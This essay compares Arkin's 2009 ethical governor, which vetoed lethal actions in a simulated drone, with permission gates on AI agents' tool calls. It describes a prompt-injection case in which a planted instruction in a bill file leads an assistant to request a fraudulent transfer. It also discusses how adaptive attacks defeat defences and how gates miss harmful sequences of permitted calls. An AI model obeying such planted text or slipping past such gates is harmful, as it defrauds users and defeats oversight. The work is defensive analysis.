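# Arkin's ethical governor for lethal robots as a precedent for gates on AI agents' tool calls

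## The governor and the tool-call gate in outline

An ethical governor is software that sits between an armed robot's control system and its weapon. It checks each lethal action the control system proposes and blocks any that would break its encoded rules. Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009 and ran it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. Companies and researchers now put similar software, called a tool-call gate, in front of AI systems that send payments, edit files and change bookings. The gate allows each operation the AI system requests, refuses it, or refers it to a human.

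In one of Arkin's simulated missions, the aircraft found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers were in a zone where the mission orders permitted attacks, and the control software issued a command to attack them. The governor checked the command against its rules, one of which prohibited attacks near cultural landmarks, including cemeteries. It suppressed the command, and the aircraft resumed its route.

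The payment comes from a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a public test suite for AI assistants. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) traces it from start to finish. An account holder asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. The file contains a message, supposedly from the account holder, telling the assistant to send money to a particular account first. The assistant obeys and requests the transfer. The gate refuses it because the account holder never named that account and it does not appear in the transaction history. The same rule also blocks payment of the genuine bill, because that account number too appears only in the file.

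The two designs share five parts: an untrusted component that proposes an action, a set of rules, evidence about the situation, a separate checker that compares the proposal with the rules and the evidence, and a switch in front of the weapon or the tool that passes on only what the checker allows.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the operations specified in that text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that retrieve data, call services and change records on a user's behalf. The user states a goal and the agent picks the steps, often revising its plan as results come in. In conventional distributed software, programmers write into the code which components call each other, so a reviewer can read the possible steps in advance. Nobody can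 do that for an agent, which is a good reason to check its steps while it works.

A tool call is the request for one such step. Microsoft described the mechanics in an April 2026 post about the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's client program receives a list of tools, each with a name, description and parameters. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, for instance a recipient and an amount. The client sends the request to the tool's server, which executes it. The protocol has no built-in check, between the model's choice and the execution, on whether this agent may use this tool with these arguments now. Vendors have begun to add such checks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, lists features from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and OpenAI under the heading of action permissions, though several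 only enforce the format of a call's arguments.

The gap matters because agents read text that strangers wrote. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such text, as in the bank's bill file. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places it in an old family of security flaws in which one channel carries both commands and data. For example, attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and programmers prevented this by fixing the structure of a query before adding any user input. This works because a database language has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

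Training a model to ignore planted instructions, or screening its input with a second model, can lower the success rate of attacks but gives no guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues cite an experiment on twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Attackers who knew how each defence worked got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Microsoft reports a 26.67% rate of policy violations in an internal test where safety instructions in the prompt were the only protection. The test used only 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and Microsoft published it while introducing a gate of its own. Both results favour a check outside the model, but they do not show that such a check will withstand attacks. Most published figures for outside checks come from fixed sets of attacks that predate the defence.

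### Discrimination, proportionality and rules of engagement

Some of the governor's rules encoded the laws of war, the international law on the conduct of hostilities. Arkin's design relies throughout on two requirements of that law, discrimination and proportionality. Discrimination means telling legitimate military targets from protected persons and objects, such as civilians, hospitals and religious buildings. Proportionality means that even when a target is legitimate, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

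Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when it may fire, and they change from mission to mission. In the simulation, they confined attacks to marked zones on the map, and one order required attacks on enemy convoys. The governor therefore needed both prohibitions, which forbid an action in stated conditions, and obligations, which require one.

Software can apply some of these norms much better than others. Once the people and buildings in view are classified, it can apply a rule about protected sites by looking up a category. The bank's gate similarly checks whether a payee is among the accounts the user has named or already dealt with. Proportionality is harder because it requires weighing military necessity against collateral damage. Arkin's group reduced it to a table that ranked targets from 1 to 5 in military necessity and set the collateral damage permissible at each rank,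 using purely hypothetical values.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, finds a similar split in ordinary business. One example is a purchasing agent that may send orders only to approved vendors and must get human approval for any purchase above 5,000 euros. Software can check both conditions before the order goes out. Fairness and proportionality, which Koch discusses as aims of organisational governance and not as law of war, need judgement about context, and a fixed rule can replace that judgement only by greatly simplifying it.

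### The common form

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, write the check as a function. Agentao is a program that runs agents inside a host application, and it settles each tool call with

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

where T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the system and P the policy in force. T and A describe the proposed action, Σ supplies evidence and P holds the rules. PROMPT means that the program asks for confirmation before going ahead. The paper treats the language model as an unreliable component and not as a malicious one. Planted text may manipulate the model, or the model may misunderstand the policy, and in either case its output counts only as a proposal.

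The governor fits this form with two answers, permit and suppress. So does the scheme in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), which separates proposing, deciding and executing, and keeps language models out of the deciding step. If the checker is correct and nothing bypasses it, no model output can make a forbidden action run. The paper presents this as a guarantee about authorisation only. The guarantee doesn't cover how the model will behave, and a harmful action that the policy permits will still run.

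The function also doesn't specify what happens when no rule applies, and the two designs handle that case differently. Arkin's governor checks the prohibitions first and, even if none applies, suppresses the attack unless an obligation requires it. Jin and colleagues' program also checks the strictest prohibitions first, and it rejects malformed calls and unknown tools. But it allows a call to a known tool that matches no rule and has no confirmation requirement. This default is reasonable for a tool that searches a folder but bad for one that moves money.

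The table matches the parts of the governor to those of the gate in the simulated bank.

| Role | Arkin's governor | The bank's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The aircraft's control software | The language model |
| Proposed action | An attack on a target | A tool call, such as a transfer to a given account |
| Rules | Laws of war, kept for all missions; rules of engagement, loaded for each mission | Three rules compiled from a written bank policy |
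| Evidence | Statements derived from sensors, mission data and outside intelligence | The user's messages and the results of earlier tool calls |
| Checker | A logic interpreter | A rule evaluator that makes no call to a language model |
| Switch | The "lethality permitter", between control software and actuators | The point where a call would pass to the bank's tools |
| Notice of refusal | The planner learns which rule the attack broke | The agent receives the rule's identifier and a reason |

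### Where the two designs come from

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine. Watt adapted his governor from an older device, which *When does a control system compute?* (2026) traces to 17th-century windmills, where it regulated the gap between the millstones. On a steam engine, a heavier load slowed the machine, the governor's spinning weights dropped, and a linkage opened the steam valve until the speed recovered. The metaphor is loose, because Watt's governor corrects an engine continuously and by degrees, while Arkin's mostly blocks or permits an action, although it can also change the weapon and the point of release. For the rest of the design, Arkin's group drew on its own earlier robot architecture, the logic of obligation and permission, and Michael Walzer's theory of just war.

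Tool-call gates come mainly from computer security. Their usual model is the reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a protected resource against a policy. The literature credits this 1970s idea to Anderson. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, a reference monitor must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The first condition, also called complete mediation, is one of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Another is least privilege, which means that each component holds only the permissions its job requires. An agent that only reads invoices should have no access to the payment tool, even if a gate checks its calls.

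Yu and colleagues cite these principles as the older basis of their field, and Zhou and Zhang apply them throughout their survey. Microsoft cites as precedent the central checks that mature systems place around sensitive resources. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes its gate as a reference monitor and claims no novelty for the principles or for applying them. According to the paper, the gate falls short of the reference monitor model because it only partly resists tampering and an adversary can route around the pattern matcher that makes the decisions.

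Arkin's governor, as a design, seems to do reasonably well on the same three conditions. It sends every lethal command through a single deliberate bottleneck, and changing the encoded laws of war requires a special two-key permission. His group developed these features through work in robotics.

A smaller literature on machine ethics does cite Arkin. In *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues count his governor among the closest antecedents of their own design, a filter for networks of cooperating machines. The filter changes a proposed action as little as it can while reducing violations of norms. Such graded correction is closer to Watt's steam-engine governor than Arkin's governor was. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) cites Arkin's governor as an early moral filter that vetoes actions at run time, and *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*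 (2026) applies the name to a controller for robots that handle objects.

The two literatures come closest in GRACE, a design that Batzorig and colleagues place in the tradition of Arkin's work. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, call it a governor and illustrate it with a language-model therapy assistant. One module works out which types of action are morally permissible, the agent chooses among them, and a guard enforces the limits. But nothing in the sources reviewed here shows that the ordinary permission layer in front of a payment tool derives from Arkin's work. The two fields arrived at the same structure, and the governor is a precedent because it came earlier and has already drawn a body of criticism.

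### Where gates differ

Designs of this form can behave very differently in use, depending on who writes the rules, where the evidence comes from, what happens when evidence is missing, who may override a decision, and which actions the check covers.

The rules are often written in layers. Arkin's design stores the laws of war separately from each mission's orders, and an order to attack cannot override an active prohibition. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for company data, in which the party responsible for a data source sets the maximum permission and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow it.

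A gate that applies its rules correctly can still allow the wrong action if its evidence is false. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that follows its lookup rule correctly but gets the wrong address from a compromised directory. The governor depended on its inputs in the same way, since Arkin's group assumed that the aircraft would be able to identify targets accurately. Evidence can also be missing. The cemetery prohibition applied only because the governor held a statement that the target was near a cultural landmark. A system fails open if it allows an action when evidence is missing, and fails closed if it blocks the action. The bank's payee rule fails closed because it treats any account the gate has no information about as an unknown recipient.

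Arkin's design lets an operator intervene with an override, and Koch's purchasing rule sends large orders to a person. The bank's gate refuses outright, though the user can make a payment possible by naming the payee.

It is hard to decide what a gate should cover. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor of tool calls observes only the actions an agent declares, so the paper moves the check down to the channels through which data enters and leaves the machine. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also works below the tool call, using a language model to judge whether the access a program requests from the operating system is safe and necessary for the task. Microsoft concedes that its toolkit judges calls one at a time and does not yet detect a harmful sequence of individually permissible calls. Arkin's governor had the narrowest scope, since it checked only lethal actions.

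## Arkin's governor of 2009 and its two simulated missions

The governor came out of a research project for the US Army. Communications of the ACM reported that Arkin proposed the project in 2006 and received $300,000 for three years' work, with one year each for an opinion survey, design, and building and testing. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, Arkin (2009) wrote that some 56% of survey respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and 66% wanted robots to meet a higher ethical standard than soldiers. He had published the design in 2007. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quoted its conclusion, where Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

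Arkin built the prototype with Patrick Ulam, a graduate student, and Brittany Duncan, an undergraduate. They used MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The governor was one of four ethical components in a larger design, which Arkin described in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017). Another component puts limits inside each of the behaviours that steer the robot, so that fewer bad proposals arise. An "ethical adaptor" restricts the robot after it has done unexpected harm. The fourth component, the responsibility advisor, deals with the operator's authorisation and overrides, and is the subject of *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009).

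The governor comes at the end of the chain. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make and ρ one of them. The governor must ensure that no ρ in the subset of unethical lethal responses reaches the actuators, which move the aircraft and release its weapons. If the control software produces such a ρ, the governor maps it to the null response ø, and no weapon fires. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's 2012 overview of the work, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, also allows the governor to substitute a different response that breaks no rule.

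### How the governor stores its rules

Arkin's group called each rule a constraint and stored it as a record with named fields. The rule that protected the cemetery looked like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Text of the ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
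| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field, the classification, assigns the rule to a class such as discrimination or proportionality, and the software uses it only to put the rules in order. The origin and the two descriptions let the governor show the operator which law or order applied when it blocks an attack. The governor's decision depends on the type, the active flag and the logical form. Inactive rules have no effect on a mission, and the flag also records an operator's override.

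The logical form is a true-or-false condition. It contains no distances or list of landmarks, so another part of the software must already have defined how close counts as "near" and which places count as cultural.

The records are in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement, all of which are prohibitions. Changing the encoded laws of war requires the two-key permission mentioned earlier. Short-term memory holds the current mission's orders, which can be prohibitions or obligations, so only a mission order can require an attack.

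The group never tried to encode all the laws of war. Arkin told Weng that this was currently impossible, and that such a system should work only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, with the rules relevant to each. He also wanted to keep it out of counter-insurgency, where its performance would be harder to predict.

### From sensor data to evidence

In the design, the governor applies its rules to labels that the aircraft's perception system gives each relevant object. Each label is a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and λ measures certainty. The mission's planners set a certainty threshold τ for each class before the flight. If τ for combatants were 0.9, a figure labelled "combatant" with a certainty of 0.8 would not yet be a lawful target. The aircraft could then manoeuvre for a better view to raise its certainty.

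All of this depends on accurate perception. Arkin's group called it a major assumption of the research that a robot could discriminate accurately in the confusion of battle and measure its own uncertainty. Arkin and colleagues conceded in 2012 that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected robots to surpass human performance eventually, because robots would have faster processing, a wider range of sensors, and data from many vantage points over military networks. Those advantages would give robots more data and let them process it faster, but it remained an assumption that the data would show who was a combatant.

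In the prototype, the evidence generator module takes in the proposed action, perception data, information about the target, the mission's map of permitted zones and any outside intelligence. From these it produces logical assertions, for instance that the target is inside a permitted zone or near a medical facility. It posts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rule-checking side of the governor reads. The generator recomputes and replaces the assertions every time the control software sends a new command. In 2009 the group had not yet settled how to weigh outside intelligence against the aircraft's own sensors, but it expected the answer to be some form of probabilistic reasoning.

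On the other side of the blackboard, the constraint marshaller fetches all active rules from the two databases and passes them to the constraint interpreter. The interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp, matches the assertions to the rules' conditions and determines which conditions are true. The group thought a more sophisticated engine could replace it.

### The order of the decision

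The algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. Within those limits, the published steps reduce to one formula:

permit = D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ R

D means that the system has discriminated the target with sufficient certainty. F₁ to Fₘ are the conditions of the active prohibitions, and all must be false. O₁ to Oₙ are the conditions of the active obligations, and at least one must be true. R means that a search has found a weapon and a release position whose expected harm is acceptable. The governor checks the formula from left to right and suppresses the attack as soon as a requirement is not met.

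The robot's response to a failure depends on where it occurs. If a prohibition applies because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. For any other prohibition, it reports the problem and replans. If no obligation applies, it continues the mission.

The governor never starts an attack. When the control software proposes one, the governor checks whether an order requires it. An obligation to attack, which would ordinarily be a reason to start one, is therefore one more condition for permission. The design has no category for attacks that are lawful but optional.

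To suppress a lethal action, the interpreter sends a message to the lethality permitter, the gateway to the actuators. The permitter then turns the outgoing command into one without lethal force.

### The search for a proportionate attack

An attack that passes the prohibitions and obligations goes to the collateral damage estimator, which follows Walzer's principle of double intention. The older doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate. Walzer added that the attacker must try to reduce them. The estimator applies this requirement by searching over weapons and release positions.

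The estimator starts with the weapon most effective against the target. For each release position that would neutralise the target, it checks the prohibitions again, this time against the weapon's blast area, and estimates the "carnage": structural damage plus civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. It keeps the permitted position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, or if no position passes the prohibitions, the estimator repeats the search with a less effective weapon. When no weapons are left, the governor suppresses the attack. The main algorithm of 2009 left this last step implicit, and Arkin and colleagues made it explicit in 2012.

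The estimates are based on the group's table of hypothetical weapon statistics for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles.

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Structural damage radius | Combatant casualty radius | Civilian casualty radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 0.5 ft | 1 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft |

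The limit on acceptable harm depends on the hypothetical table of military necessity mentioned earlier, which grades collateral damage as none, low, medium or high.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

At level 5 the table forbids nothing, so for the most important targets only the prohibitions limit the damage. Levels 3 and 4 are identical. Arkin told Weng that a human assigns the level, so the hardest part of the proportionality judgement happens before the software runs.

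The published search minimises harm only among the release positions for one weapon, and it stops at the first weapon that yields an acceptable result. It therefore tries a less destructive weapon only if the stronger one yields no acceptable result.

### The muster in the cemetery

The two missions that Arkin's group described in 2009 use the same map and the same simulated aircraft, a fixed-wing drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The drone flies a set route and is authorized to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". The first zone contains a cemetery, and the second contains a hospital and an apartment building. The mission area has no known high-priority targets, so the group set military necessity at 2.

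The group also made the control software as aggressive as possible, purely so that the governor would have something to stop. By default, it attacked any enemy it had identified. In a real deployment, they expected the control software to have ethical limits of its own.

In the first mission, the aircraft finds a muster, a gathering of enemy soldiers, at the funeral described earlier. Arkin and colleagues say they modelled the scene loosely on a real event. The evidence generator posts assertions that the target is within a kill zone, has been discriminated, is near a cultural landmark and is a muster. The interpreter evaluates the cultural-property rule. Both parts of the rule's condition are true, so the prohibition applies, and the governor stops before evaluating the obligations or searching for a release position.

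The full text of that rule lists buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charitable purposes, as well as historic monuments, but not cemeteries. The group treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and the outcome depended on that decision.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the second mission the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The control software again proposes an attack.

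None of the prohibitions applies at first, even though the hospital is close. The cultural-property rule forbids attacking a target near a landmark, but the hospital rule, as the group applied it here, forbids damaging the hospital, so it applies only once the estimator starts testing particular bombs at particular points. One of the mission's orders requires engaging enemy convoys, so the obligation test succeeds and the search begins.

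The estimator tries the GBU-12. At one candidate position, the circle of structural damage covers the hospital, and the estimator rejects it as a breach of the laws of war. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the target isn't important enough to justify the harm. Eventually it finds a position that leaves both buildings standing. The governor permits the attack, although no position eliminates civilian casualties entirely and the chosen one may kill whoever is in the taxi.

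A possible death in the taxi must have counted as "low" collateral damage, because the table permits nothing higher at necessity 2. If the planners had rated the convoy 1, the same attack would have been forbidden. The group describes the necessity inconsistently, as "relatively low" when introducing the missions and "moderate" when explaining the convoy. Because the bomb was acceptable, the published steps would not have led the estimator to try a Hellfire. The missile's civilian casualty radius was 20 feet, so it might have spared the taxi, but it had a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb.

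### The cemetery rule without its evidence

In both missions the governor had the evidence it needed. The published logic also determines what the governor would do without that evidence. The analysis below is based on that logic, and Arkin's group did not report a test of this case.

If the cemetery is missing from the map and no sensor or outside source reports it, the evidence generator makes no assertion about a cultural landmark. It still asserts that the target is a muster, has been discriminated and is in a kill zone. The two-valued logic suggests that the interpreter treats a missing assertion as false. If so, the rule's condition becomes TRUE AND FALSE, which is false, so the prohibition does not apply and the decision process continues.

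Whether the aircraft then attacks the funeral depends on its orders. The group quotes an order to engage convoys but none to engage musters, although the aircraft had authority to attack musters. Without such an order, the governor would still suppress the attack, but not because of the cemetery. If the soldiers were in a convoy driving through the unmapped cemetery, the order would apply. The governor would then permit the attack as long as the estimator, using the same incomplete map, found an acceptable release position.

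Missing evidence pushes the various tests in different directions.

| What is missing | Test affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient certainty about the target | Discrimination | Attack blocked |
| The cemetery | Prohibition | Rule does not block |
| The identification of the target as a convoy | Obligation | Attack blocked, unless another order applies |
| Civilians near the target | Proportionality | Harm underestimated, attack easier to permit |

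Discrimination and obligation fail closed because an attack can't go ahead without a positive finding on each. The cultural-property prohibition fails open, since it stops an attack only if the system detects protected property. Certainty thresholds don't help, because they set how sure the system must be about something it has detected, and an undetected cemetery has no certainty score to compare with a threshold.

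The direction comes from the way the condition is written and not from the rule being a prohibition. The ban on attacks outside the kill zones is also a prohibition. The evidence generator reports when a target is *within* a zone, so the ban presumably applies whenever that assertion is absent, and a missing map of the zones would block every attack. The cemetery rule could work the same way, with a condition such as

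TargetDiscriminated AND NOT AreaConfirmedClearOfLandmarks

Now a gap in the map stops the attack. But the aircraft also can't fire anywhere that nobody has surveyed, and someone has to decide what counts as confirmation. The payee rule in the simulated bank involves the same tradeoff.

Arkin's wider design does respond to bad estimates, but only after the weapon has landed. The ethical adaptor compares the damage the governor predicted with the damage that sensors and ground forces then report. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises a number Arkin's group calls guilt. As the number passes successive thresholds, the robot loses its weapons for the rest of the mission, the most destructive first. In one simulated example, the robot drops a bomb after predicting no civilian harm. Two civilians die, a nearby building is badly damaged, and the guilt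 value goes up. This can prevent a repetition, but it doesn't add the missing people or buildings to the governor's evidence.

### What the simulations tested

The missions tested the governor's logic and showed that its parts worked together. Given correct assertions, the interpreter applied the rules in the intended order, the permitter blocked the command, and the estimator found a release position that met its limits. The group knew what the governor ought to do in each mission, and the aircraft did not misidentify a target or overlook a building in either one.

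Arkin told the Army that the project had met all its goals and that the group had run a series of scenarios, documented in videos and a book. His report lists these outputs but doesn't include the rates at which the governor would block lawful attacks or permit unlawful ones over many varied missions, or a comparison with human operators facing the same scenes. Such rates would have meant little without a realistic model of faulty perception, because the experiment assumed accurate discrimination. Arkin told Weng that the prototype was there to prove the concept, that it was just one way to do the job, and that it "was not intended to be fielded".

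### What became of the project

The project ended around 2010. Asked whether the Defense Department would use the architecture, Arkin told Communications of the ACM that "you just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback". The grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the department, which he thought might reflect its level of enthusiasm. But officials kept talking to him, and he took that as a possible sign of interest. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports that scientists from the Army's research laboratory gathered to hear him speak on the subject in September 2014. None of these accounts mentions a governor on a real weapon.

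*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) instead adapts the design to health care, for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so that caregivers misread a patient's feelings and the relationship suffers. The robot would sit in on a session and intervene when either person's dignity was threatened.

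The health-care governor keeps the split between generating evidence and applying rules, and its rules have almost the same fields as the military ones, with a new field for the response. The military governor only had to grant or withhold permission to fire, but a mediator has to choose what to do, so each rule leads to a particular intervention. Four prohibitions cover yelling, foul language, interrupting and withdrawn silence, and two obligations require that the patient stay until the end of the session and that everyone remain safe. The robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, and the rule against yelling applies when the patient's voice stays a set amount above that average for a set time.

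This changes the governor's purpose from restraining the robot it is attached to, as in the military version, to applying rules about people's behaviour. It also changes the consequences of an error. The rule about staying in the session applies when the seat sensor has detected no one for long enough, so a missing signal triggers the action. A faulty sensor would make the robot interrupt for no reason, which is awkward but hardly dangerous. Shim and Arkin added the delay because the sensor can also fail to detect patients who are only shifting in their seats.

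In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes evaluating the robot's conduct by showing videos of simulated interventions to people aged 60 or older and interviewing them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. In early 2017 Arkin told Weng that tests with Parkinson's patients were still to come.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2025 paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues with two Lockheed Martin engineers, reuses the convoy mission, with its hospital, apartment building and taxi, as a worked example. Lockheed Martin is one of seven contractors on ASIMOV, a programme that DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described in December 2024. ASIMOV aims to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. DARPA stressed that the programme builds no weapons, and the programme's manager said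 that nobody yet knew whether such measurement was possible.

The paper proposes generating many variants of the mission in simulation and scoring the weapon's behaviour in each. The 2009 prototype never had this kind of testing. A score of 0 would mean that the proposed use is illegal, 1 would mean that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers would mean that it improves on that minimum. A letter after the number would record ethical capabilities beyond the law, such as an active effort to reduce civilian deaths. The paper reports no scores.

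## The objections raised against the governor

Noel Sharkey, Andreas Matthias and several other critics of the governor wanted to ban autonomous weapons, so some of their arguments concern any armed robot. Their other arguments concern the governor's design, and these also apply to software that checks an AI agent's payments or file edits.

### Dependence on other systems

The simulated missions assumed accurate perception. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, attacked that assumption in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He called the governor a "back-end system", meaning that it relied entirely on information from other systems that still had to be built. On its own, it could not distinguish between a combatant and a civilian, or between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank".

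He doubted that those other systems would arrive soon. Sensors might establish that something was a human being, but not much more, and he expected at most limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within the next fifty years. His example of existing technology was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database and dives on the radar if it isn't friendly. The Harpy can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

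Arkin did not dispute the gap, and in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* he listed better target discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining". He put battlefield use of ethical autonomy "a decade or two away" in his chapter of a United Nations collection, UNODA (2017). He and Sharkey differ on this point mainly in their forecasts.

A stronger answer came from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who also opposes the weapons. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argued that discrimination is much easier in narrowly restricted domains. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian targets, and tanks and military aircraft have distinctive shapes and radar signatures that existing systems recognise reliably. Some difficulty remains even in such domains, because a warship that needs its whole crew just to stay afloat is no longer a threat, and so no longer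 a legitimate target, but may look the same on radar.

A payment gate works in an unusually restricted domain, since it receives account numbers and amounts as text and doesn't depend on image recognition. But it still gets its facts from other systems, so its reliability depends partly on which systems those are and whether an attacker, or the agent itself, could have written what they contain.

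### The claim that the governor had no inference engine

Sharkey also wrote that the governor "has no inference engine". This is wrong about the 2009 prototype, because its Lisp constraint interpreter drew inferences from the assertions about the target. Arkin's group called the interpreter a reasoning engine.

Even with that correction, nothing in the published design contradicts Sharkey's broader point that the governor could not do the common-sense reasoning that discrimination and proportionality require. The interpreter could determine whether a formula was true, but it could not add to its evidence. Given the information that the target was at a funeral, for example, it could not have inferred that some of the people there were probably civilians.

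He is also partly right that the governor lacks a method for resolving conflicts between laws in novel situations. It does have a crude method, in which prohibitions override obligations. Two prohibitions can't conflict over an attack because both forbid it. But this method works only once the software knows which rules apply. The people who wrote the conditions had to decide whether an ambiguous rule would cover a new situation.

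A gate that enforces a 5,000-euro threshold for human approval would have the same limitation if it only checked each call against each rule. It would allow two orders of 4,900 euros to the same vendor without approval, even if they were really one purchase.

### Terms that software can apply

A program needs a precise definition of every term in its rules, and Sharkey argued that the laws of war provide no usable definition of "civilian". The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

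The governor takes "combatant" as a label from the perception system, so the people who build that system have to define the word. Sparrow's examples show how much the correct label depends on context. In many war zones, men carry weapons as a matter of honour without taking part in the fighting, and an old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. An unconscious soldier separated from his comrades is not a legitimate target, but a computer could easily mistake him for one lying in ambush.

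Arkin told Weng that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". He is more cautious in his chapter for UNODA, where he acknowledges that ethical rules are usually abstract, that their conditions can mean different things in different contexts, and that they often conflict. Both statements can be true of different rules. A ban on bombing hospitals is explicit once the hospitals are marked on a map, but a rule about who counts as a combatant still needs a lot of interpretation before it can be applied.

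Business rules vary in the same way. Software can look up an "approved vendor" in a list, but applying "confidential" or "suspicious", like applying "civilian", usually takes judgment. If a gate's rules contain such words, someone or something has to decide whether they apply.

### Easy and hard proportionality

Arkin had suggested that robots might calculate proportionality better than humans. Sharkey replied that this concerned only the easy proportionality problem, which is to reduce collateral damage by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had software for that, called bugsplat. He imagined an attack near a school with 200 children, in which such software might select a bomb that killed 50 children instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether the expected military advantage justifies attacking at all. Sharkey considered this a qualitative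 judgement that only an accountable human commander should make.

The governor's damage estimator mostly solves the easy problem. For the hard problem, the governor has only the military-necessity rank and the table of limits. Sparrow lists what a commander would need to consider, including other ways to reach the same objective, the consequences of waiting, and the chance of another opportunity. The table includes none of these factors, so they can affect the outcome only if the person who chose the rank considered them.

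Arkin's best reply is that a human does make the hard decision. In his UNODA chapter, the governor permits an attack only if it finds an obligation "derived from a human commander". But the order in the simulated mission was to engage enemy convoys, and whoever gave it could not have known that a taxi would be parked beside this one. The human judged a category of targets in advance, and the software applied that judgement to a specific case with more information than the human had.

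A gate can similarly cap a refund or limit a database export to the columns a task requires. Does anyone also decide whether this refund or export should happen at all, and what do they know about the case when they decide?

### The words "ethical" and "guilt"

Sharkey's longest argument is about language. He borrowed it from Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist who had criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the code will do. He suggested calling the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something.

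Sharkey applied this test to "guilt", the variable that Arkin's wider design uses to disarm the robot. He compared it to a thermostat that cuts off the heat at a set temperature, and proposed calling it a "weapons disabler". People feel guilt because they know they are responsible for something, but the robot's variable involves no such knowledge. He feared that lawmakers who heard of robots with guilt and compassion would believe that engineers had nearly solved the moral problems of automated killing.

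He illustrates where the morality lies with a care home whose owner saves money by letting elderly residents freeze. The law forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The people who required the thermostat made a moral decision, but nobody would call the device ethical. Writers on robot ethics call such human decisions operational morality, as distinct from functional morality, which assumes that the machine itself has enough agency to decide.

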